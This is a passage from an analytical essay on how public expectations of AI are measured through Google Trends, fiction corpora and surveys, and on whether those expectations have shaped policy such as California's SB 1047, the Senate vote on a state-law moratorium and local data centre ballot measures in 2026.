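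Rafe and Das had reason to switch off those links, since adding them made forecasts of patents worse. But removing the links from patents to searches left the average error in forecasts of searches in 2023 at 0.295 on the index's scale. Another part of the model also uses recent patent counts to forecast searches, and removing those counts raised the error to 0.316, a change small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore does not show that patents help to predict public attention or that they cause it.

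Rafe and Das also looked for a break in the relationship between patents and searches in 2022. For each month of that year, they tested whether separate models for the 12 months before and after it made better predictions than one model for the whole period. The evidence of a break was strongest for February, which had no major AI event. November, when ChatGPT was released, ranked 11th out of 12.

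This does not mean that ChatGPT attracted little attention, because Stewart's comparisons show otherwise. The test lacked a clean comparison because all 12 later periods include at least one month after ChatGPT's release. A better study would compare daily searches around the dates of many product releases with searches on ordinary days. It would need to exclude searches for the products' own names, which become common only after people have heard of them.

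### The unexplained jump of summer 2025

On 5 June 2025, the Google Trends scores for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply and stayed high for 58 days, until 1 August. The next day they fell back to their earlier trend of steady growth.

This rise in searches began and ended overnight, which looks more like the result of automated searches or a change in the data. Public attention usually fades gradually, even when it arrives suddenly. The rise is therefore probably unrelated to the decline in Americans' support for AI that Jones dates to that spring.

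One suggested cause is a European Commission consultation on its rules for high-risk AI systems. The consultation opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and ran for six weeks, so neither date fits well. There are several other possibilities:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A news story, campaign or policy debate | News coverage and similar searches, such as "AI dangers", rise on the same dates |
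| Automated searches | The rise is limited to exact phrases or a few places, and other search engines show nothing similar |
| A fault or change in Google's data | Unrelated terms jump on the same dates, or the rise disappears from later downloads |
| A suggested search in a widely used product | The rise consists mostly of the suggested wording, in places where the product is available |

Google removes most automated searches but admits that some remain. It sometimes leaves them in on purpose, so that the people running them don't learn that it has noticed. It also filters out searches made by its own AI products, AI Mode and AI Overviews, and a temporary failure of that filter could produce an increase in recorded searches that starts and ends suddenly.

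Search data sometimes contain faults. Moon and Barlev found that scores for nearly every term they examined had spiked or collapsed worldwide on 30 October 2023, but the anomalies were gone when they downloaded the data again on later days. The easiest way to check the 2025 jump is therefore to repeat the download, and the next easiest is to look at unrelated terms such as "weather".

Hourly scores could have shown whether the searches dropped off at night, as human searches do, but Google provides them only for the past week. The jump may appear in *GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, 2026), which contains daily copies of Google's lists of suddenly popular searches in 125 countries from November 2024 to January 2026. If the jump was large enough for Google to list, the archive should show where it began and which related searches rose with it.

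Nobody appears to have confirmed any of these causes. Until someone does, a study of public concern about AI should report its results with and without those 58 days.

### Google Flu Trends and the case against search data

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is the best-known failure of search data. It used 45 searches to estimate flu levels before official reports came out. Its developers chose those searches from 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 official data points. With so many candidates, some matched by coincidence, and the developers had to throw out searches about high school basketball, which is popular in the same months as flu.

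In early 2013, Google Flu Trends' estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official figure. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. News reports probably led some healthy people to search for flu symptoms, but one winter of alarming coverage cannot explain two years of errors. Google had also begun suggesting further searches, including flu treatments, to people who looked up the illness. Google closed the service in 2015.

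These errors were discovered because official flu figures were published every week. No official figure exists for what the public expects from AI, so an index of AI expectations could be wrong for years before anyone noticed.

Franzén (2023), in *Big data, big problems*, argues that scientists should stop using Google Trends, after an unplanned test of whether its results could be repeated. Raubenheimer (2024), in *Of babies, bathwater, and big data*, re-examined her evidence and attributed the anomalies to a combination of factors. Moon and Barlev point out that her search term was so rare that different dates fell below Google's privacy threshold on each download, which made the series appear to fluctuate wildly. Their reply is convincing for common terms such as "AI", but Franzén's result is a good reason to distrust the data for rare ones.

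The review by Hölzl and colleagues is harder to answer because it concerns how researchers use search data. They examined 360 social science studies published up to 2021. Only 35% checked whether the search terms measured what the researchers intended, 7% compared more than one sample, and 15% raised the problem that Google's users may not represent the wider population. Four studies dealt with all the problems the review identified. Peer-reviewed studies did no better than the rest.

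Some of these problems are beyond researchers' control. Google publishes no margins of error and does not disclose how it draws its samples. Hölzl and colleagues emailed the company to ask about this and received no reply. In 2016 and 2022, Google also changed how it collects data without explaining the changes, so a shift at the start of either year could come from the new method rather than from a change in what people searched for. In China and Russia, most people use other search engines.

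Moon and Barlev accept most of these criticisms but consider the tool useful when researchers avoid series with zeros, investigate spikes and compare the results with other evidence. They recommend it only for large effects. By that standard, the tripling of AI searches that Stewart found is good evidence of growing attention, while a 5% fall in searches for "AI safety" would be very weak evidence of a decline.

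### When people ask a chatbot instead

People can now put many of these questions to a chatbot instead of Google. Those who are curious about AI probably use chatbots more than others do, so searches for AI may shrink faster than searches of all kinds, which would lower the scores. The scores would not change if both shrank at the same rate.

If 2 of every 1,000 Google searches are about AI, and a tenth of all searches then move to chatbots, including half of those about AI, Google is left with 1 AI search in every 900. The score falls from 100 to 56, although people are asking as many questions about AI as before.

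People seem to take different subjects to chatbots than to search engines. *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (Bhuiya, Ali and colleagues, 2026) analysed Google's annual lists of prominent searches from 2011 to 2025. Mental health accounted for 1.78% of the questions on these lists, a smaller proportion than other researchers had found in conversations with chatbots. The comparison is rough, because Google selects the lists and favours searches that are rising quickly. But if people do prefer to discuss personal worries with a chatbot, questions such as "will AI take my job" could be among the first to disappear from search data.

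*Year in Search 2025* (Rogers, 2025) reports that people ask Google questions in a more conversational way now that it has AI features. For a term entered without quotation marks, Google Trends counts every search that contains all of its words, in any order. Longer questions are more likely to contain both "AI" and "job", so the score for "AI job" could rise even if interest in the subject did not. Google's explanation of its filters also doesn't make clear whether Trends counts questions typed into AI Mode as searches.

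Comparing searches about AI with similar searches on other topics could partly correct for people moving their questions from search engines to chatbots. "Should I change careers" is also a personal question about work, and people may be moving it to chatbots at about the same rate as "will AI take my job". If searches for the AI question fell while searches for the career question held steady, people would probably be losing interest in the AI question. If both fell together, the move to chatbots would be a more likely explanation.

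## Fiction as a record of imagined AI futures

A corpus of fiction can show which AI futures a culture finds imaginable, even in periods without surveys. Many of the futures people now ask search engines and chatbots about appeared in stories long before anyone could build the machines. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* recounts how, in the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus forges women of gold to help him in his workshop.

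Fiction cannot show which imagined AI futures readers think will happen, because stories need conflict. Hermann (2021) adds in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* that writers often make AI humanlike or autonomous for drama.

### Imagining a future and expecting it

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, studied imagination and expectation separately. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none studying scientific or technical subjects. Half the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT's release, and half in 2024–25. The students described a very negative and a very positive future with AI, however unlikely. In another part of the interview, they said what they expected to happen.

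More than half of the students found a negative future easier to describe than a positive one. They borrowed from films, and one answered "Like the Matrix!" Their positive futures were mostly brief and close to the present, with smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. But they mostly thought the disasters were improbable or 100 to 200 years away, while modest conveniences seemed achievable.

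Vicsek and Pinter call this difference between negative and positive futures an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of detailed positive stories. Their explanation is plausible, although a sample of 60 students in one city cannot show how common the gap is. Researchers who survey people by asking them to describe a possible AI future could easily mistake the gap for pessimism.

The interviews also show that stories reach people who have not watched or read them, which viewing figures would not measure. Only 15 of the students liked science fiction, but 50 mentioned it without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

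Students in the later interviews relied less on films and more on their experience with tools such as ChatGPT. Fiction may therefore be a better guide to how people imagine technologies they have not yet used.

### Four hopes and four fears

The best-known classification of AI stories is in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019), which surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted the futures in them into four hopes, each paired with a matching fear. A hope can turn into its matching fear when people lose control of what they wanted.

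AI might let people live much longer (immortality), but someone who replaces more and more of her body may lose her identity (inhumanity). It might free people from work (ease) or make them redundant (obsolescence). A bookkeeper has control over the change if she hands her invoices to a machine so that she can go home early, but not if her employer hands them over and dismisses her.

AI might also satisfy people's desires, for instance as a perfect friend (gratification), until they prefer machines and no longer need each other (alienation). In this case people may give up control gradually, through choices they enjoy, without anyone taking it from them. Finally, AI might give its owners power over other people (dominance) and then turn that power against its owners (uprising). This is the only pair in which the machine takes control.

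Cave and Dihal's categories describe stories from the English-speaking West. Nobody has a complete list of AI stories to sample from at random, so a corpus like theirs depends on which works the researchers know and consider important. It can show that these hopes and fears recur, but not how common each one is. Including nonfiction also mixes imagination with expectation, because an essayist who writes about living forever may be predicting it, while a novelist need not expect her plot to happen.

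### What the British public made of the eight futures

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey that asked the British public about the eight futures. This is the same survey in which a quarter of those who described AI mentioned robots. The market research company GfK ran it for the BBC with an online panel and weighted the answers of 1,078 people to match the British population. The 15% who had not heard of AI, or were unsure, skipped the questions about the futures.

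The others read one statement about each future, in random order and without any sign that the statements came in pairs. They rated how likely each was to come true, from 1 to 10, and how they felt about it, from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, scores of 8 to 10 count as "likely" or "excited" and scores of 1 to 3 as "unlikely" or "concerned".

| Future | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Likely | Unlikely | Excited | Concerned |
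|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Do more everyday tasks | 53% | 48% | 5% | 29% | 13% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 42% | 7% | 17% | 34% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 35% | 12% | 8% | 51% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 30% | 16% | 7% | 45% |
| Immortality | Improve medicine so much that people live forever | 19% | 19% | 28% | 25% | 21% |
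| Alienation | Make people prefer AI's company to each other's | 20% | 18% | 25% | 8% | 51% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 26% | 11% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | Make people more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 30% | 8% | 38% |

Respondents' concern about a future was a poor guide to whether they thought it likely. Obsolescence and alienation each concerned 51% of respondents, but about twice as many thought obsolescence likely as thought alienation likely. Across the eight futures, the correlation between the percentage who thought a future likely and the percentage concerned about it is −0.28, though with so few futures this could easily be chance. The German study by Brauner and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship across 71 statements.

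Concern outweighed excitement for six of the eight futures, including two that Cave and Dihal class as hopes. For example, 30% of respondents were concerned about a perfect friend and 11% were excited. Perhaps respondents saw the fear paired with the hope, as the theory of pairs predicts.

Some of the differences in likelihood come from the wording. To agree with the statement about ease, people only had to believe that computers would do more tasks, whereas the one about immortality required believing that people could live forever. The statement about obsolescence was meant to be about jobs but mistakenly covered relationships too, so it overlaps with alienation. Cave and colleagues write that most respondents thought the first four futures likely, but none of the four reached 50%, and many people chose the middle of the scale.

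Respondents tended to think the futures they had heard of were more likely. The correlation between those two columns is 0.82, which is unlikely to arise by chance even with only eight futures. Repetition may have made some futures more believable, or people may hear more about developments that really are likely. The survey asked whether they had come across each idea "in the media or in conversation", so the answers cover news as well as fiction. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when they described AI, and every work they named was a film or television series.

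The survey predates ChatGPT, so its percentages are out of date, but some of the language has lasted. In a later wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people still commonly used the word "scary" to describe their feelings about AI.

### A catalogue of 115 machines

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) classifies fictional machines rather than the futures that Cave and Dihal classified. The researchers worked with seven members of a Japanese association of science fiction writers, six critics and a novelist. The group chose 115 machines from stories published between 1912 and 2019. It looked for machines from different periods and media, and gave priority to influential works and unusual machines. When several machines were alike, it kept the original.

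Two experts scored every machine on features such as friendliness, consciousness, command of language, network connection and human shape. They used a five-point scale from 0 to 1. For example, a machine shaped like an animal got 0.25 for human shape. The experts' scores agreed closely: Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86.

The researchers then treated each machine's scores as coordinates and measured the distances between machines. Their clustering method starts with every machine in a group of its own. At each step it merges the two groups whose union adds least to the differences within groups, until only one group remains. The researchers stopped at four:

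| Type | Machines | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Human shape, consciousness, fluent speech | Astro Boy, the robots of *I, Robot* |
| Buddy | 26 | Consciousness in the form of a vehicle or tool | HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Network connections, wide abilities | Skynet in *Terminator*, Wintermute in *Neuromancer* |
| Machine | 18 | Little consciousness, language or learning | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

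This method produces groups even if the data have no natural ones, and the researchers chose the number of groups. They also included scores for a machine's independence and its makers, although they had decided that neither suited a numerical scale. The four types are a convenient way to organise the machines, but another team could reasonably have found three or six.

Because the corpus includes only original machines, a humanlike robot copied in fifty novels would appear in it only once. The 40% of machines in the human group therefore does not show how often readers meet such machines. The corpus is better suited to showing the range of machines that writers have imagined and how that range has grown. It contains no infrastructure AI from before 1970, for example, when Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* described one that ran over telephone lines.

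The hostile machines that people remember are not typical of this collection. Friendliness scores average about 0.73 for all 115, with averages of 0.84 for the human type, 0.82 for infrastructure, 0.58 for machines and 0.56 for buddies. Skynet, which tries to exterminate humanity, belongs to one of the two groups with the highest averages.

### How the choice of works changes the result

Osawa and colleagues' corpus has 55 machines from Japan, 52 from the United States and eight from elsewhere, and they acknowledge that their results may reflect Japanese culture. A corpus of English-language works is also biased. Cave and colleagues note that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having AI as a friend, so Western stories about alienation may not represent fears there.

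Choosing famous works can give a few authors too much influence. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a project that uses science fiction to improve robots' behaviour, has a reading list of hundreds of works. The list includes Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* and, as separate entries, the stories "Robbie", "Runaround", "Reason" and "Evidence" from that book. Anyone who used the list to count visions of the future would count Asimov's several times.

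A database search relies less on the researchers' taste, but famous series can still dominate the results. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, found 113 films about robots or AI by searching IMDb. They used software to sort 565 pages of plot synopses into six groups by which words occurred together. AI is mostly humanity's enemy in the largest group, which has 27% of the classified text, and mostly helps people in the second largest, which has 22%.

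These groups partly reflect film series rather than ideas about AI. The helpful group consists mainly of *Star Wars* films, so its typical words include "imperial" and "falcon". *Terminator* films make up much of the enemy group, and the *Matrix* trilogy much of another. The percentages measure amounts of text, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than one with a short one, and 27% is not the share of AI films that have a hostile machine.

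*Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) selects nine films for their popularity, each with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb. It links the dystopian live-action films with pessimism about technology. Votes reasonably indicate that many people have seen a film, but this threshold probably excludes most films that circulate within one country. Peiro and colleagues note that China and India sold the most cinema tickets in 2019, while Chinese and Indian films stayed mostly in their home markets.

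#### Published works and widely read works

Critical acclaim is a poor guide to how widely a novel was read. When the Stanford Literary Lab combined several lists of the twentieth century's best novels with lists of yearly bestsellers, only eight of the bestsellers also appeared on the best-novel lists. A corpus of acclaimed novels would therefore leave out most of what the largest audiences read.

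Researchers who want to know which futures writers could imagine should include obscure works in their corpus, since an idea counts even if hardly anyone read it. If they want to know which futures the public encountered, they should give more weight to works with large audiences. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) describes a collection that covers both kinds of book, with 1,934 novels from 2001 to 2021 ranging from prize nominees to bestsellers. It was not built to study AI, but researchers could search it for AI stories and compare the two kinds.

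#### The delay before publication

A novel often appears a year or more after its author finishes it, and a film can take much longer. *Blade Runner* came out in 1982 but is based on a 1968 novel. *I, Robot*, published in 1950, includes a story first published in 1940. A researcher who used only the later dates would date these ideas at least ten years too late. For the same reason, most novels and films released in 2023 are weak evidence of how writers reacted to ChatGPT.

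Writers can also be slow to take up a new technology. Walton's *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) covers short stories from roughly the previous decade, when systems that learn from data came to dominate AI. Most of the stories were still about whether machines can feel, love or rebel. Even Hugh Howey's "Machine Learning" (2018), about robots that build a lift into space, has little to do with the technology in its title. Walton chose the examples by hand, so they illustrate the delay without measuring it.

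Old works also stay in circulation. *The Terminator* came out in 1984 but was still the first thing that came to mind for many of the students in Budapest. The date of a work shows roughly when an idea became available, but not when the public took it up or dropped it.

### Does fiction make people afraid of AI?

Campaigners and researchers often complain that films have taught the public to fear the wrong things. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI "had a Terminator in it". Cave and colleagues say that British tabloids use Terminator pictures even for fairly harmless AI news.

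Alternatively, writers may draw on fears people already have. Long before computers existed, Jewish folklore included stories of golems, clay servants that escaped control. Osawa and colleagues read the humanlike robots of Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* as a reflection of slave labour and racial discrimination. On this reading, the play gave a new form to an old fear that oppressed people would revolt.

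Writers also respond to real machines. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* describes how film AIs began to use networks in the 1980s, as real computers did. In *WarGames* (1983), a schoolboy stumbles on a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Infrastructure AI also appears late in Osawa and colleagues' corpus, which fits this pattern.

The timing of the rise in concern weakens the claim that films are the main cause of today's fear. Pew found that concern among Americans jumped in the first months after ChatGPT's release. *The Terminator* had been famous for decades by then, so it cannot by itself explain why concern rose then. It could still have influenced how people interpreted ChatGPT. Some of the Budapest students thought recent progress had made science fiction more believable.

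*The Pygmalion effect in AI* proposes to test for influence with Granger causality, which asks whether past values of one series help predict another. Its time series cover films, scientific research and regulation, but researchers could apply the same test to films and public fear. The delay between writing and release would make the result hard to interpret. If a film written during a wave of public anxiety reached cinemas three years later, just before a second wave, it would appear to predict the second wave even if it had no effect on anyone.

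*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used national survey data to test whether watching science fiction influences attitudes to AI. As with news, people choose what they watch, so a correlation between viewing and attitudes in such a survey would not show which came first.

#### Experiments with stories

Experiments avoid this problem. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 young adults to one of two full-length films. One group saw *Robot & Frank*, about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief and his service robot, and the other saw a film about a man who says he has built a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what humanoid robots are. People with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those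 who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there two weeks later.

Random assignment supports only the first of these steps, that the film gave people a clearer idea of robots. Those who then felt connected to robots may have liked them all along. The study is also small and used one friendly robot, so it is weak evidence about frightening films. It shows that a story about AI need not put people off AI. Appel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a factual leaflet did.

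The two experiments measured understanding, feelings and willingness to use a robot, but neither asked people what AI would do in the future. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment with text and pictures as part of a national survey, but they measured support for developing, funding or banning AI, which is an attitude rather than an expectation. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi came closer to measuring expectations, but they used news instead of fiction. To find out whether fiction changes expectations, researchers would need to show each person a frightening AI film, a friendly one or an unrelated one, and ask for the same forecasts before the film and some weeks after it.

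Until someone does this, the evidence that films create fear of AI remains weak, though there is fairly good evidence that they supply the images for it. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction* (2026), a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that the effect on the public is complex and depends heavily on context. The effect varied even among the Budapest students. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others believed it exaggerated real problems, and a few found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI in response.

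## Whether public expectations have changed policy

Governments can respond to public expectations of AI, whatever their source. A state senator who learns that her voters expect mass unemployment might write a bill to slow automation. But she might write the same bill because a union asked for it, because an employer in her district just laid off 500 people, or because her party wants an issue for the next election.

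To show that public opinion changed a policy, a researcher needs evidence that people held the opinion before officials acted, that officials knew about it, and that they acted on it. The researcher also has to show that lobbying, a particular incident, or party strategy does not explain the decision better.

The polls that campaigners take to politicians may not measure what people expect from AI. They usually ask whether people support a bill, and someone can support a bill on AI safety without expecting a catastrophe.

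### What officials know about opinion

Americans send Congress more than 81 million emails, calls and other messages a year, according to Noveck's (2025) written testimony to a House subcommittee. These messages do not give officials an accurate picture of public opinion. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) found that 80% of senior congressional aides considered constituents' opinion very or extremely important when advising their bosses, but most could describe it only to a limited extent. Some aides thought letters from businesses represented constituents better than letters from constituents did.

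A lobbyist can influence an official by changing her impression of what voters want, so lobbying and public opinion are not always separate explanations for a decision.

The voters officials do hear from may also differ from the average poll respondent. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that state legislators respond to both their constituents and national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their state.

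### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested what makes state legislators pay attention to AI. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some emails contained a story, others expert information, and a control group received only a description of the organisation. Each email also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story, as they explain in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

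The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had engaged after a control email, about 13 in every 100 would have engaged after a story. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expert information, and they found no difference between the ethical and economic emphases.

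Engagement with the emails is weak evidence that legislation will follow. A click takes little effort, and it may come from an aide or from a legislator who opposes regulation and wants to know the other side's arguments. To become law, a bill needs a sponsor, a majority and usually a governor's signature, and interest groups can intervene at every stage. The emails also came from a think tank rather than constituents, so the experiment showed that a story can win officials' attention but did not test whether the public's expectations can.

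In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes an experiment that came closer to lawmaking. He briefed about 75 members of a southern state legislature on four real bills each, chosen at random from 16, and examined whether the briefings changed their positions. Researchers could adapt this design to AI by giving legislators a poll of their own constituents on some AI bills but not others, and recording their votes.

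### Tweets from the public and from Congress

Public attention to AI tends to come before attention from Congress, at least on social media. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public tweets containing the hashtag #AI with 1,477 AI tweets from members of Congress, week by week from 2017 to 2019. When public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their typical variation, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more AI tweets in the same week. Schiff reports this as a 22% rise over a baseline of 6.7 a week, but 1,477 tweets in three years is about 9.4 a week, which would make the rise 16%. Congress had much less influence on the public, at about 2%.

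A second model, which used tweets from earlier weeks to predict later ones, also showed the public leading. Schiff warns that neither method can establish a cause. For example, a news event could prompt both groups to tweet, with ordinary users reacting faster than congressional offices.

Public tweets about AI's ethical and social effects had no statistically significant influence on Congress. Yet the share of Congress's AI tweets that were about ethics grew from almost none to about half, while the public's share grew only from about 5% to 8%. Congress's concern about AI ethics probably came from elsewhere, perhaps the press or academics.

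These results measure attention, so they are not direct evidence of what people expected. The people who tweeted about #AI in 2018 were also an unusual group, which Schiff thinks explains why they wrote so much about innovation.

### Governments that create expectations

Governments can also influence public expectations. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) analysed the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and offered their own leadership as the response. Their visions of the future differed considerably, in line with the countries' politics and cultures.

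Governments also spend heavily on the futures they describe, which makes those futures more likely. Bareis and Katzenbach call this a "performative lock-in function". It resembles the cycle of promises and requirements that Van Lente described, except that the government both makes the promise and pays for the work.

In *The political imaginary of National AI Strategies*, Paltieli makes a related argument about democracies. He reads their strategies as helping citizens picture a future in which AI improves democratic government. Official documents can show what governments wanted people to imagine, but not whether people did. The Ipsos survey can't show this either, because it began after all four governments had published their strategies. Official promises may be one reason so many people in China expect AI to change their lives, but everyday experience of AI products may be another.

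There is reasonable evidence that officials in France, Germany and China tried to create expectations. The strategies are not evidence that officials were responding to expectations the public already had.

### California's SB 1047 and its rival polls

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. It would have required companies to run safety tests on advanced AI and made them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. By then, supporters and opponents had each published polls that seemed to show Californians agreed with them.

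Supporters of SB 1047 relied on polls by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI). In AIPI's July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), people read that the law would make companies "conduct safety tests". They then read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering" and expected "red tape". In August, opponents published a poll with a very different question. Just before answering, people read that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could drive companies out, "taking investment and jobs away from California".

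| Poll | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024 | 59% | 20% | 22% not sure |
| Opponents of the bill, August 2024 | 28% | 46% | 26% neutral |

The opponents' poll is the weaker evidence, because its question describes the bill as burdensome before asking for an opinion. AIPI's question gives arguments from both sides, but its summary of the bill is flattering, since few people would object to safety tests or "appropriate precautions".

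After criticism of such polls, AIPI wrote another with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University who is sceptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten voters favoured SB1047. This is the best of the polls because Ball helped to choose the wording.

Another of AIPI's polls, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*, found 65% in favour and 25% against. Support among Republicans was 57%, compared with 44% in July. A shift that large probably came more from differences between the polls than from Republicans changing their minds, which suggests that many respondents had no firm view of the bill.

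Newsom almost certainly knew that polls existed. Economic Security California Action, a group that backed the bill, commissioned another, which ran from 11 to 13 September, while the bill was awaiting his decision. But there is no sign that any poll determined what he did. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. AI companies had also lobbied against the bill.

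The veto therefore went against the best measure of public opinion, though the governor could reasonably have doubted that voters felt strongly about such a technical bill. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans. Public support may have encouraged him, but he had also received advice from an expert group he set up after the veto.

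### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. *Leading on Common Sense AI Safety*, a statement from a member of the California Assembly, reports that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later admitted she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill. Her vote therefore cannot have been a response to public opinion about the moratorium.

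While the moratorium was still in the bill, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed it. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. In answer to another question, which mentioned protections for children online, 70% said that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI and technology. That wording makes the 70% figure less reliable than the 59%, although both come from an organisation that campaigns on children and technology.

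On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators could easily have known about the poll, which came before the vote, but it is much harder to show that they acted on it.

The 99 votes against the moratorium do not show how many senators opposed it. Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, cast one of them. By the time of the vote the moratorium was certain to fail, so senators had little to gain by defending it.

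The vote also has other good explanations. The moratorium would have invalidated laws that states had already passed, so state officials in both parties had their own reasons to fight it. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove the moratorium, had negotiated a compromise with Cruz but backed out of the deal, citing the need to protect children and artists. Opposition among Republican voters probably made it safer for Republican senators to side with their states, which would make public opinion a contributing cause at most. Interviews with Senate staff about the calls and polls they received that June would be better evidence of its influence than the vote.

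The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which he could do without a vote in Congress.

### Data centres in 2026

The strongest evidence that public opinion has changed policy concerns data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Few people had heard of them in 2024, according to *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (Levy, 2026). By May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, according to a Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In October, ABC News found that about two-thirds opposed building new ones anywhere in the country.

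On 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, voters favoured limiting development in 40 of 41 local contests on data centre measures, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 restrictive measures, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres. In Ashville, Ohio, they voted against upholding the terms for their village's negotiations with the data centre company EdgeConneX. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of large developments.

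Voters decided these contests themselves, so there is no need to show that officials knew their opinion or acted on it. Party strategy is not a good explanation for the results, because Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

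The 40 contests are still a poor guide to the whole country. Twenty-one of the 41 were in Ohio, and nine of the measures were non-binding. Measures are also most likely to reach the ballot where residents are already fighting a project. National polls point in the same direction, but a typical town, where nobody has proposed a data centre, might not vote so heavily against one.

It is also unclear whether these votes were about AI. Voters expected the data centers to raise electricity bills and leave less water. Persily thinks wider anxiety about AI also affected how people saw the buildings. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard focus group participants call them "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". A survey asking people why they voted for a ban could separate the two motives. For now, the results are good evidence that expectations about electricity and water can change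 local rules, but much weaker evidence that expectations of mass unemployment or loss of control can do so.

#### How officials responded

Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, which Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, took their growing scepticism as a sign of public pressure, but he said at the Newsweek event Mills describes that he had not seen the governors' own polling.

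Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected as Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centres was critical to his victory. He said that ranchers everywhere he went were worried about their water (*AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026). But Tucker has reason to credit his own promise, and he might have won without it, since Democrats also won the Texas governorship and a majority in the state's House of Representatives.

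The Associated Press expects tougher regulation to follow the election. Most of the newly elected officials have yet to take office, so it is not yet known whether they will keep their promises. If they pass new rules in 2027, researchers should be able to compare states with similar public opposition but different winning parties.

### Whether AI matters enough to sway votes

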